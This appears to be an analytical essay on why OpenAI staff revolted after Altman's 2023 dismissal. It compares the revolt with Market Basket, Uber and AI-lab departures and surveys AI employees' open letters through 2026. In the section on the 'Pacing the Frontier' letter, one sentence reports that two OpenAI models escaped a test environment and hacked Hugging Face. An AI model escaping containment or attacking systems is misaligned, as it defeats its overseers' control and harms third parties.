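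*OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reported on Monday that some employees had stayed up all night debating what to do, and that many were frustrated by how little they had been told about the dismissal. Employees who signed a letter to the board called on the directors to resign, appoint new independent directors and reinstate Altman and Brockman. They accused the board of undermining "our mission and company" and of being "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", and complained that it had never given written evidence for its allegations, despite many requests. Murati's name was first on the list. Sutskever also signed, and at about five in the morning he posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

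Altman knew about the letter before the board received it. During a 14-hour exchange of texts between Sunday evening and Monday morning, he asked Murati whether it was time to send it. She replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just did not want Altman's "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI that OpenAI was trying to build). Altman may not have written the letter, and the signers may have been sincere, but after his dismissal he discussed when to deliver a supposedly independent staff protest with the executive who signed it first.

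The directors held out through Monday. They were prepared to test whether employees would quit, a person with direct knowledge of the negotiations said, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They never did, and at about ten on Tuesday night OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return under a new board of Taylor, the economist Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats at that point, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

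### How many signed

Published signature counts differ mainly because staff were still signing when reporters counted. Slashdot's *Nearly 500 OpenAI Employees Threaten To Quit Unless Board Resigns* gave one of the earliest figures. A count of 505 soon followed. Tech Monitor (2023) set it against a workforce of 700, which implies 72%, but later reports put the workforce at about 770, so the true share at that stage was closer to two thirds. Jones (2023), in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*, reported more than 700 by mid-afternoon in San Francisco, and Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) reported at least 725 the next day. Other published totals are 738 and 745, and Field (2026) gives "more than 750".

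| When or where the count appeared | Signatures | Share of 770 | Not signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Monday, 20 November | 505 | 66% | 265 |
| Monday afternoon | more than 700 | at least 91% | fewer than 70 |
| Tuesday, 21 November | at least 725 | at least 94% | at most 45 |
| Later total | 738 | 96% | 32 |
| Later total | 745 | 97% | 25 |
| Field | more than 750 | over 97% | fewer than 20 |

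The last three figures could all be correct if each records a later moment, though some may be less precise than others, and the headcount is itself approximate. Whichever figure is right, more than 95% of employees signed, which agrees with what Brockman and Taylor have each said, and roughly one to three dozen did not.

Most of them signed quickly. The letter mentions the Microsoft group that Nadella announced at about eleven on Sunday night, so nobody can have signed the final text before then. The count of 505 already included Sutskever, who signed at about five in the morning. Roughly 500 people therefore seem to have signed overnight, about 200 more during Monday, and only a few dozen after that. This pattern is consistent with one of Granovetter's cascades, but also with several hundred people reacting independently to the same two announcements, and the published counts are too coarse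 to show which is right.

Signing the letter did not commit anyone to leave, since it said only that the signers "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, as quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. Business Insider interviewed current and former employees a couple of weeks later, and one former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), which summarised the interviews, noted that staff saw Microsoft as slow and bureaucratic. Insiders said that employees were ready to leave but would have looked for jobs at other AI start-ups. If that is right, some staff would have left OpenAI, but hundreds were not about to move to Microsoft.

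### What the witnesses said about their reasons

Sutskever's change of sides was the most dramatic. He testified that he had "not expected" employees "to feel strongly either way" about the dismissal, contrary to one journalist's claim that he had expected them to cheer. He then avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's plan to take in OpenAI's staff, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The Irish Times reported that staff had been pressing him to change his position. Asked at the trial why he had done so, he said that he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI and added, "It was a Hail Mary", an American football term for a desperate last throw (Piedmont Exedra, 2026).

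At the trial, Sutskever stood by his criticism that executives who lack correct information cannot reach "any grand goal", and he blamed his fellow directors for rushing, inexperience and accepting poor legal advice, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. His signature therefore reflected his judgment of what would happen to the company without Altman, not trust in him.

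Murati gave a similar reason. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, and that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Toner, however, said that Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" after the dismissal and seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to it. Toner said that Murati was waiting to see how the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". In Toner's view, Murati did not understand that the decision's legitimacy depended largely on her.

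The two accounts are compatible. Murati may have thought that complaints about management did not justify a dismissal, and that the board therefore owed her team a better reason. The directors may have thought she had given them the reason herself. Murati texted Altman on Sunday that the board had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you", so she knew the reasons by then, though she may not have found them convincing.

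Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, was neither an executive nor a director, so her testimony is closer to that of an ordinary employee. She told the jury that she signed the staff letter because she thought Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from disintegrating. She feared that without him the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about AI safety. A version of loyalty to the mission thus led her to support the chief executive against the board whose job was to protect that mission. She also testified to worrying that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those who had left. She quit in 2024 after OpenAI decided to dissolve her team.

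The directors and the staff disagreed about what the mission required. Sutskever described a meeting at which executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying with something to the effect that it would be consistent, and thought she had put it even more directly. OpenAI's Charter, which puts the company's duty to humanity first, gave her position some support. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but his own answer at the time was "definitely" no. The letter repeated her remark, so hundreds of employees who had heard almost nothing about Altman's conduct read that a director was willing to see their company destroyed.

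All of these witnesses had reasons to favor one version of events. Sutskever held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion at the time of the trial and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. He and Murati had both founded companies that compete with it. Musk's lawyers called Campbell to show that OpenAI had neglected safety, and Toner and McCauley were defending a decision after which they lost their board seats. It is also more comfortable to say under oath that you wanted to save the company than that you feared your boss or wanted to sell your shares. But the witnesses did not simply say what suited one side. Sutskever's evidence helped Musk's attack on Altman's character and damaged Musk's claims about broken promises, and Campbell thought Musk's own AI company probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI.

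### Testing the explanations

Personal loyalty to Altman probably explains some of the earliest and riskiest acts, such as the resignations of Brockman, Pachocki and Sidor on Friday, before Microsoft had announced anything and before anyone knew whether colleagues would follow. Loyalty explains the other signatures less well. People devoted to Altman should have been glad to work for him at Microsoft, yet staff told Business Insider they were relieved not to have to go. One employee said that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that millions of dollars were at stake. Murati and Sutskever had spent months documenting his faults. Most signers seem to have wanted OpenAI with Altman in charge, which looks more like loyalty to the company than to its leader.

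The role of money is harder to assess. Employees were about to sell shares in a tender offer (an arranged sale to investors) that valued the company at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) considered the deal almost certain to fail without Altman. The board's action on Friday put the deal at risk immediately, so concern about money could have influenced every later stage of the revolt. Sohail, in *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, adds that Microsoft's promise to match their pay was only verbal and that one employee doubted it would cover the equity they would lose. Employees worried about their shares therefore had good reason both to threaten to leave and to hope they would not have to.

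Money is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because so many people signed. If half of the 770 employees had little to gain from the sale, and all 32 people missing from the count of 738 came from that half, 353 of those 385 employees (92%) would still have signed. The same arithmetic applies to any motive that only part of the staff shared. Either most employees had some reason to sign, or signing was so easy that people with no strong reason joined in. Sutskever's testimony is also evidence against a purely financial explanation. He said he was not concerned about losing his equity, and someone worried about that would probably not have started the fight, although he did not foresee how staff would react.

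Fear that the company would collapse is the explanation with the most support in sworn testimony, since Sutskever, Murati and Campbell all gave it as a reason. It also fits the timing of the letter, which staff signed in large numbers only after they had somewhere else to go and had learned that Altman was not coming back. But the staff largely created the danger themselves, because OpenAI would fall apart if they left and each of them expected the others to leave. Signing the letter was meant to prevent the collapse but made it more believable. Singh describes the same coordination problem in military coups. Staff who would have accepted a new chief executive on Friday, had they all expected their colleagues to do the same, could sincerely believe by Monday that only Altman's return would save the company.

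Microsoft's offer probably made that belief much stronger, but it did not create the support for Altman. Most employees had publicly backed him on Saturday night, more than a day before Nadella's post. On Sunday, employees had less to lose by leaving, and their colleagues became more likely to go too. Nadella testified that hiring the OpenAI team and matching its pay and equity could have cost Microsoft nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar, so the company had seriously worked out what the plan would involve. Other employers were also recruiting, and Jones mentions Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as a rival bidder for OpenAI's staff, but only Microsoft offered to keep the team together under Altman.

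The board said little about its reasons, which made all of this easier. From Friday to Tuesday, employees had only a phrase about candour, a second statement in equally general terms, and Lightcap's assurance that nothing serious lay behind them. Nadella, who had far better access than most employees, told the court that he "never got clarity" about the reasons. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the reporter Keach Hagey, concludes that the directors failed to persuade executives and employees that Altman should go. Sutskever testified that he had not expected staff to feel strongly, which helps explain why the directors were so poorly prepared to win them over.

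Reading the memo might not have led the staff to back the board. Murati and Sutskever knew its contents best, and both still signed the staff letter once they believed that the company was about to collapse. A defender of the board could plausibly answer that they signed after the staff had already turned against the directors, and that the same evidence might have been much more persuasive on Friday afternoon if Murati had presented it. But she would have had to explain to her colleagues why she had helped to bring about the dismissal, and she showed no wish to do so. The memo also contained enough second-hand claims that Altman's allies could have disputed parts of it within hours.

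Social pressure and fear of reprisal could explain the later signatures better than the earlier ones. Someone who had not signed was one of about 265 people, many of them presumably asleep, when the count stood at 505, but one of only 32 when it reached 738, and a returning chief executive could easily work out who those 32 were. Some employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign, and Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that many were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the few who did not sign, says that before OpenAI fired him, a lawyer asked about his loyalty to the company and what he had been doing during the board's dispute with Altman, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. Nobody deciding whether to sign that Monday could have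 known about those later questions, but a reluctant signer might have feared something like them.

The evidence best supports a mix of motives that mattered at different times. A small group acted out of loyalty or anger on Friday. Most of the staff then began to fear for a company in which they had both a purpose and a financial stake, and the directors gave them no reason to think the risk worthwhile. By Monday afternoon it had become awkward, and possibly unwise, not to sign. The proportions are guesswork, because only three of the roughly 740 signers have given sworn explanations that received much attention, and lawyers chose those witnesses for what they knew about Altman, not because they were typical.

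The letter combined three questions in one public act: whether employees wanted Altman back, whether they would accept another chief executive if their colleagues did, and whether they would really resign. Employees could have answered these separately in a secret ballot that weekend. The few who did not sign did not necessarily support the board, since some may have been on leave or unwilling to sign anything.

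Staff thought they were choosing between a popular chief executive and directors who would not explain themselves, not between Altman and a rule they knew he had broken. Even a secret ballot would have measured only their opinion on that first choice. Only the executives who had supplied the evidence came close to facing the second. They helped the board act while the matter was private, then changed sides when the consequences of supporting it became clear.

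## Other companies whose leaders were removed or walked out

In 2014, supermarket workers in New England forced a board to take back a chief executive it had dismissed. They had no share options, and no rival company had offered to hire them all. In 2025 a different board at the same company dismissed the same man, and the staff kept working. The two episodes are useful to compare with OpenAI because they had different outcomes even though the leader and the employer were the same.

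### Market Basket in 2014

Market Basket is a family-owned grocery chain that had 71 stores and 25,000 non-union employees in 2014. Arthur T. Demoulas became its chief executive in 2008 and controlled the board until 2013, when a relative who had voted with him switched to a rival branch of the family. The new majority dismissed him in June 2014 on the grounds that he had failed to give directors information or to meet them when asked, according to a Delaware judge, Laster (2026), in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*. Publicly, the board said more vaguely that new managers would help the company "maximize its potential", according to *We Are Market Basket* (Ton, Kochan and Reavis, 2015).

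Three and a half weeks later, most of the 200 people at headquarters, the 300 in the warehouses and the 65 truck drivers walked out. They went six weeks without pay and had no legal protection. The board fired eight managers it considered ringleaders, and the strikers ignored two deadlines to return. Store employees picketed in their free time and urged customers to shop elsewhere. Sales fell by more than 90% in less than two weeks. Ton and colleagues write that every store stayed open, but a witness whom Laster quotes said that all of them eventually closed. In late August the rival branch agreed to sell its 50.5% of the company to Demoulas and his family for $1.6 billion, and he returned with his management team.

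At most 565 people, about 2% of the workforce, took part in the original walkout, whereas more than 95% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter there. The walkout succeeded because nothing reached the shops without these workers, and because customers joined in. The engineers who keep an AI lab's computing clusters running may have similar leverage. If so, the outcome of a dispute at a lab would depend more on which employees take each side than on how many do.

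Employee share ownership cannot explain the walkout, since all nine shareholders belonged to the Demoulas family, but money may still have mattered. The company put 15% to 20% of eligible employees' annual pay into a profit-sharing fund and paid several bonuses a year. When the fund lost money on a $46 million investment in 2008, the board that Demoulas then controlled used company cash to make up the loss. He and his three sisters together owned just under half the company, so other shareholders bore most of the cost. Pagano and Volpin's account of an alliance between manager and workers fits Market Basket better than OpenAI. Employees feared that without Demoulas the owners would sell the chain and cut pay and benefits, although the interim chief executives promised not to make major changes.

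Demoulas's quarrel with the board was partly about this generosity. At a 2009 meeting, directors asked whether he should have sought their approval for a staff bonus of $20 million to $40 million. He answered that his style was "not to come back to this board to request and ask for permission". In mid-August 2014, the Boston Globe published documents from the board's meetings. The walkout continued for almost two more weeks, during which strikers could have read that their leader had rejected the board's oversight of their own bonuses.

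This case comes closest of those here to showing staff backing a leader they knew was defying a board, but it was not a clear breach of the rules. A retired judge hired by the board to examine Demoulas's business deals with relatives had rejected the claim that the deals were improper. Employees may also have seen the directors as one side in a family feud and felt no special duty to obey them.

Demoulas says he had nothing to do with the walkout, but Laster found that he had led it. One of his senior lieutenants testified that Demoulas had asked more than once whether they could get store managers to lock the doors if the other side of the family fired him. The strikers may still have been sincere, as OpenAI's signers may have been, and going six weeks without pay is much stronger evidence of conviction than signing a letter.

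### The same chief executive in 2025

After the buyout, Demoulas's sisters held about 60% of the company. They gradually replaced his allies on the board with three outside directors, who complained that he would not provide budgets or bring his managers to meetings. In spring 2025 these directors heard that his lieutenants were telling store managers to be ready to choose sides. Demoulas had also paid employees $15 million of company money, without asking the board, to thank them for their support in 2014. The company had more than 30,000 employees, so the payments averaged less than $500 each.

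The directors prepared for a revolt before they acted. They hired lawyers and three public relations firms and formed a committee that excluded Demoulas's one remaining ally on the board. In late May they suspended him with pay, along with his lieutenants, his children and his brother-in-law. They told the press they did so because of "credible allegations" of plans for a walkout. Other executives ran the business while a law firm interviewed directors and 24 current and former employees. Mediation failed in September, and the board dismissed him.

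Demoulas fought the decision in court and denied planning a work stoppage, WBUR (2025) reported. Two of his suspended lieutenants visited more than 25 company sites to rally support. But employees kept working, according to The Salem News (2025). In April 2026 Laster ruled that the directors had acted in good faith, and noted that the company had performed well since the dismissal. Demoulas will not appeal, Boston 25 News (2026) reported.

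The board may have prevented a walkout by suspending the likely organisers first. In Singh's terms, nobody with authority inside the company was left to tell employees that their colleagues were about to act. Demoulas's side was also unclear about what it wanted. GBH News (2025) reported that, eight weeks after the suspensions, even two executives the board had fired called a boycott a matter of personal choice. Fear may also have kept employees from walking out. One of two pro-Demoulas headquarters workers interviewed for *What's happening inside Market Basket?* (Chesto, 2025) said the atmosphere was more hostile than in 2014.

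A walkout may also have been unlikely whatever the board did. In January 2025, months before the suspensions, a recently retired executive told two directors he doubted that workers would walk out. Thomas Kochan, one of the three who wrote the 2014 case study, told the Boston Globe columnist Leung in June that a family dispute over succession was "too abstract" to move the average worker. Leung added that higher grocery prices would make a boycott harder on customers. According to a commentary in InsideLowell (2025), many of the store workers were too young to have taken part in 2014 and were less sentimental about the company.

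No one can say how much the board's preparations contributed to the calm. But the directors removed a popular chief executive for resisting oversight and kept the business running, which OpenAI's board failed to do. Leaders could use the same method against staff who defended the rules. A chief executive might prevent a protest by suspending the five employees most likely to organise it and giving everyone else a plausible reason.

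### Uber's petition for Travis Kalanick

Kalanick resigned as chief executive of the ride-hailing company Uber in June 2017 after five shareholders demanded that he go, as Jenkins (2017) recounted in *‘Nobody Cares About Uber More’*. Uber had been through months of scandal, including a former engineer's account of sexual harassment. Within about a day, more than 1,000 employees, nearly 10% of the workforce by the estimate in Axios' *More than 1,000 Uber employees ask for Travis Kalanick to return*, signed a petition to bring him back "in an operational role". The letter, which appears in The Next Web's *What culture problem?* (2017), gives the number as over 1,100.

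Employees signed by logging in with their Uber credentials, so the names were probably genuine, and anyone who signed could expect the company to know. The petition also urged colleagues to contact board members. Other employees opposed it, including one quoted by TechSpot who called it "ridiculous" and said that Kalanick had known about the company's cultural problems and ignored them. The board did not reinstate Kalanick, and that August Uber hired Dara Khosrowshahi from the travel company Expedia to replace him.

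Many Uber employees held shares or options, so a financial stake in the company does not by itself produce a mass revolt. Its effect depends on which outcome employees think will protect it. Altman's absence threatened OpenAI's share sale. At Uber, large investors had pushed Kalanick out, and employees could reasonably think their shares would be worth more without him. Uber's staff also knew much of what had gone wrong, because the scandals had been in the news for months. Since Kalanick had resigned, his supporters were asking the board to overturn a decision that the company described as his own.

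### Following a leader out of an AI lab

The other AI industry cases are departures, none of which began with a board dismissing a chief executive. They are better evidence of how easily researchers move as a group than of whether staff would back a leader against a board.

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research when he left at the end of 2020. He and a group of colleagues, a small minority of the staff, founded Anthropic the following year. Amodei has since cited differences over safety and a lack of trust in OpenAI's leadership. The group had no employer lined up, so its members had to create a company and find investors. Their departure supports the hopeful reading of staff, because they gave up established positions over what they saw as a matter of principle. But it didn't restrain the leaders they had left. OpenAI lost some of the people most likely to object to its leadership's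 conduct, and they were no longer on staff when the board removed Sam Altman in 2023.

In March 2024, Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Inflection AI, and his co-founder Karén Simonyan to run a new consumer AI division. Most of the staff at Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi, also moved to Microsoft. Inflection's board did not resist. Microsoft paid the company to license its models, and the money helped to compensate investors. Britain's competition authority treated the hiring as a merger, then cleared it. The deal suggests that Microsoft could have carried out its 2023 offer to hire OpenAI's staff, though Inflection was a much smaller company. It is weak evidence of personal loyalty, because anyone who stayed would have been working for a company that had lost its leaders and most of its team.

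Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab after leaving OpenAI in 2024, and a group of OpenAI employees soon followed her, as Field (2026) recalls in *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months*. In January 2026, Murati told an all-hands meeting that she had fired Zoph, a co-founder and the chief technology officer. Two researchers, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, resigned by Slack message during the meeting. The Decoder reported that this surprised Murati, and that five people left that week, four of them for OpenAI.

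Accounts of the dismissal differ. Woo and Palazzolo report in *Thinking Machines Exodus Tests Investor Appetite for a $50 Billion Valuation* that Murati cited poor performance and talks with competitors. The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague* (2026) also mentions a contentious meeting between Murati, Zoph and other employees shortly beforehand. OpenAI told its staff that it did not share the concerns about Zoph's ethics, and that two days before the dismissal he had told Murati he was thinking of leaving.

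The dismissal may not have caused the other departures. Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* that, according to an OpenAI executive, the company had been working for several weeks on hiring Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the company's staff told them that the departures had more to do with money than anything else, and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". The same person mentioned frustration over the company's product plans. Field reported that Zoph left OpenAI again after five months. Researchers who follow a colleague to a new employer may do so out of loyalty, or because the same employer made them a better offer.

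### What the comparison rules out

| Case | Equity at stake | Ready destination | Reasons given by the board | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Yes, with a share sale pending | Yes, Microsoft | General: a lack of candour | Chief executive returned |
| Market Basket, 2014 | No, but profit-sharing and bonuses | No | General in public: new managers would improve the company | Chief executive returned and his family bought out its rivals |
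| Market Basket, 2025 | No, but profit-sharing and bonuses | No | Specific: alleged plans for a walkout | Staff kept working and the dismissal stood |
| Uber, 2017 | Yes | No joint offer | Few; he resigned under investor pressure after public scandals | Petition failed |
| Anthropic's founders, 2020–21 | Yes, in OpenAI | No, they created one | None; they resigned | A rival lab |
| Inflection, 2024 | Yes, in a start-up | Yes, Microsoft | None; the board accepted a deal | Most staff moved |
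| Thinking Machines, 2026 | Yes, in a start-up | Yes, OpenAI | The chief executive gave the reasons, and accounts differ | Five people left in a week |

The 2014 Market Basket strike is evidence against the idea that staff revolt only when they own equity or have another job waiting. Self-interest could still explain the strike, because the strikers expected to be worse off under the new management. If personal loyalty to the leader were enough on its own, Demoulas's second dismissal should have caused more trouble. Having another job waiting seems to affect the form of staff action more than whether it happens, because it lets employees leave or threaten to leave, and without that option they have to strike.

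In both successful revolts, the board also gave a thin public explanation, and most of the senior managers who spoke up sided with the dismissed leader. At Market Basket in 2025, the board gave a specific reason and suspended the leader's closest managers along with him. This fits Singh's theory. OpenAI looks unusual in combining a popular leader, a share sale that depended on him, and an employer offering to take the whole workforce. With all three in place, the revolt formed within days, whereas Market Basket's employees had been protesting on Demoulas's behalf since 2013.

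These comparisons can't show how often staff revolt, because reporters and researchers mostly write about companies where something dramatic happened. Boards regularly dismiss chief executives, and in most cases the staff carry on working. Market Basket in 2025 is a rare well-documented case where staff did not revolt, and it attracted attention mainly because they had revolted in 2014.

The same selection makes shared features look more important than they are. Suppose boards give vague reasons in nine out of ten dismissals, and the vagueness has no effect on staff. Two revolts picked at random would then both follow vague explanations 81% of the time. A fairer test would list every chief executive dismissed at comparable companies over several years and record what the board said and what the staff did in each case.

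## Staff petitions and open letters: with leadership or against it

OpenAI's employees in 2023 and Market Basket's strikers in 2014 acted on behalf of a leader. Staff at AI companies have also petitioned about military contracts, legislation and the pace of research, sometimes for things their leaders did not want. An open letter to a government can look like a rebellion even if the signers' bosses agree with it, and signing the same letter may take more courage at some companies than at others. Interpreting each letter therefore requires knowing whether signing it put employees at odds with their own chief executive.

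### Google's military contracts

In April 2018, Google employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asking him to pull the company out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and to promise that Google would never build technology for war. About 4,000 people eventually signed, a little under 5% of the roughly 85,000 who then worked for Alphabet. Newspapers printed the letter without their names. Google's managers had defended the contract, so signing meant opposing them. About a dozen employees also resigned. In June the company announced that it would not renew the contract, and it published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons.

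Maven is still the clearest case of AI staff jointly overturning a decision by their own leadership. In *Gird your loins, Musk v. Altman got its jury*, Nusca (2026) recalls it as a success for the staff. The concession cost Google little money, because the contract was tiny by its standards.

The new principles were a formal rule, and later events were a rare test of whether staff would defend one. In May 2024, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of the lab, signed an internal letter arguing that Google's contracts with military organisations went against the principles. Google kept the contracts. In February 2025 it removed the passage ruling out weapons from the principles, and no protest on the scale of 2018 followed.

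In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions on using its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei refused. More than 300 Google employees and more than 60 at OpenAI, some of them anonymous, signed an open letter asking their own leaders to stand with Anthropic. The letter is hard to classify as for or against leadership. Sam Altman had said that he shared Anthropic's limits, so OpenAI's signers were asking him to act on his stated position more than opposing him. Anthropic then lost its government contract, and OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified military work, which it said contained similar limits. This put Altman at odds with signers who thought that OpenAI should have refused any deal while the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic, but they had signed before they knew of the agreement.

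The letter that Google staff sent to Pichai that April was more clearly against leadership. More than 600 people, including some at DeepMind, demanded that Google reject a deal to put its Gemini models into classified military operations. Directors and vice presidents were among the signers, Nusca reports. Google was negotiating the deal at the time and had proposed contract language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without a human "in the loop", while the Pentagon preferred to allow all lawful uses. Pichai and the signers may therefore have agreed on some of the limits, but he was pursuing a contract that they wanted him to refuse.

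Six hundred people are about 0.3% of Alphabet's current workforce of roughly 190,000. The count is early, and the Maven letter had weeks to gather names, but the drop from nearly 5% is large. Nusca attributes it to Google and its rivals becoming more eager for government business. That would make a concession less likely, and people have less reason to sign a petition they expect to fail.

### Secrecy, regulation and OpenAI's structure

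In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbade criticism, and to give staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and outside experts. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. Only five were current employees, and the four at OpenAI all withheld their names.

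The letter made few allegations. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint in the newspaper interview that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, gave at the time. He said that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the signers may have given so little detail because their agreements with the company barred them from saying more. OpenAI had told former employees a few weeks before the letter that it would not enforce its non-disparagement terms, so the letter did not cause that change.

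Staff had wanted a private way to contact the board, which would have made it easier for directors to supervise the leadership. But only four of the company's more than a thousand employees backed the request, all anonymously, whereas hundreds had signed a letter seven months earlier demanding that the old board resign.

In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) signed a letter urging California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans, and would have protected whistleblowers. Newsom vetoed it at the end of the month. OpenAI, Google and Meta had objected to the bill, so their current employees who signed were contradicting company policy. Signers at Anthropic and xAI risked little, because Anthropic's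 CEO, Dario Amodei, had told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Musk had supported it in public. The total therefore includes current staff who disagreed with their employer, current staff who agreed, and people who had already left.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the judge in Musk's lawsuit to consider a brief arguing that the nonprofit's control was essential to OpenAI's mission and should not end in the planned restructuring. The group acted together to defend a formal rule against the leadership, but all of them had already left the company. The following month, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would keep control. The attorneys general's powers surely influenced that decision more than the brief did.

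One of the twelve was Rosie Campbell, the safety researcher who had signed the 2023 letter to keep OpenAI from disintegrating. Her two signatures are consistent if she was loyal to the mission and changed her mind about what threatened it. But she defended the chief executive while she worked for him, and defended the formal structure only after she had left. The record of petitions contains no comparable group of current employees defending the formal structure.

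In October 2025, a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly backed it. A month later, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI among the signers, but nobody from the leadership of any of the three. It found no signers at Meta or xAI. The only chief executive it found who had signed was Peng Zhang of the Chinese company Z.ai.

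### Pacing the Frontier at OpenAI and Anthropic

Nine months later, 1,171 employees of the same companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter about slowing AI down. It starts from the labs' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. The signers warned that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control, and that no company or country could slow down alone without serious disadvantage. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing such research.

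The text went online on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. It had 1,134 signatures late that evening, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and more than 1,200 the next day, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). A few days later, Willison, a programmer who writes a blog on AI, quoted a count of 1,324.

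The signatures reliably come from employees, because signers had to use a company email address or send proof of employment, such as a photograph of their badge, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). Signers could then hide their names from the public, and 267 of the first 1,134 did, according to a count by akrolsmir (2026), a GitHub user who copied the list on the first day.

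At OpenAI and Anthropic, however, staff who signed were agreeing with their leaders. Amodei and several of his co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had resigned in protest at Altman's dismissal in 2023. Both companies officially endorsed the letter, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The leaders had also spoken first. On 4 June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause, and on the day the letter appeared, Altman said in a podcast interview that the world might have to pace AI development.

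In the signers' defence, many must have signed before their employer announced its support, since about 86% of the 1,324 names were already there on the evening of 28 July, the day both companies made their announcements. The Decoder names Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI as the organisers, and neither is a lab. Still, Anthropic staff had known their company's position for nearly two months, and if OpenAI worked on the text, some of its employees presumably knew its position too. Nobody has published what people were told when they were invited to sign.

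The demand was also easy for the labs to accept, since it required nothing of them at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, told Nolan that they did not want a pause, only the option of one later with a third party's support. Huxiu quotes a more suspicious commenter on the forum Hacker News, who asked whether the leading labs wanted to change the rules because openly available models were catching up with theirs. If that is part of the explanation, staff and leaders shared a commercial interest. The comment is speculation, and it fits badly with how frightened some of the signers sounded.

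Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admires the drafting because people could sign without believing that a slowdown was needed yet or endorsing any particular view of the danger. He reprints a clause-by-clause criticism by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who calls the result "softpedaling". Both are describing a trade-off between making a stronger statement and getting more signatures, which partly explains why 15 people at three labs signed the superintelligence statement while more than a thousand signed this letter. The Hugging Face breach and a year of rapid progress must also explain some of the difference, and the leaders' support probably does too, but all of these factors changed at once, so comparing the two totals can't separate their effects.

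The signers' comments are more informative than their signatures because each person chose the words, but only 70 of the first 1,134 signers left one. Several went well beyond their employers' position. Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make a catastrophe much more likely. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wrote that the risks were too great for voluntary commitments by companies and called for binding regulation now. At OpenAI, Micah Carroll thought that an indefinite ban on AI development might soon be necessary, and David Clyde feared every path without a negotiated slowdown soon. Others leaned the opposite way. Joseph Krisciunas, also of OpenAI, called his endorsement conflicted because he opposed regulatory capture, and Jason Wolfe began by agreeing with OpenAI's policy.

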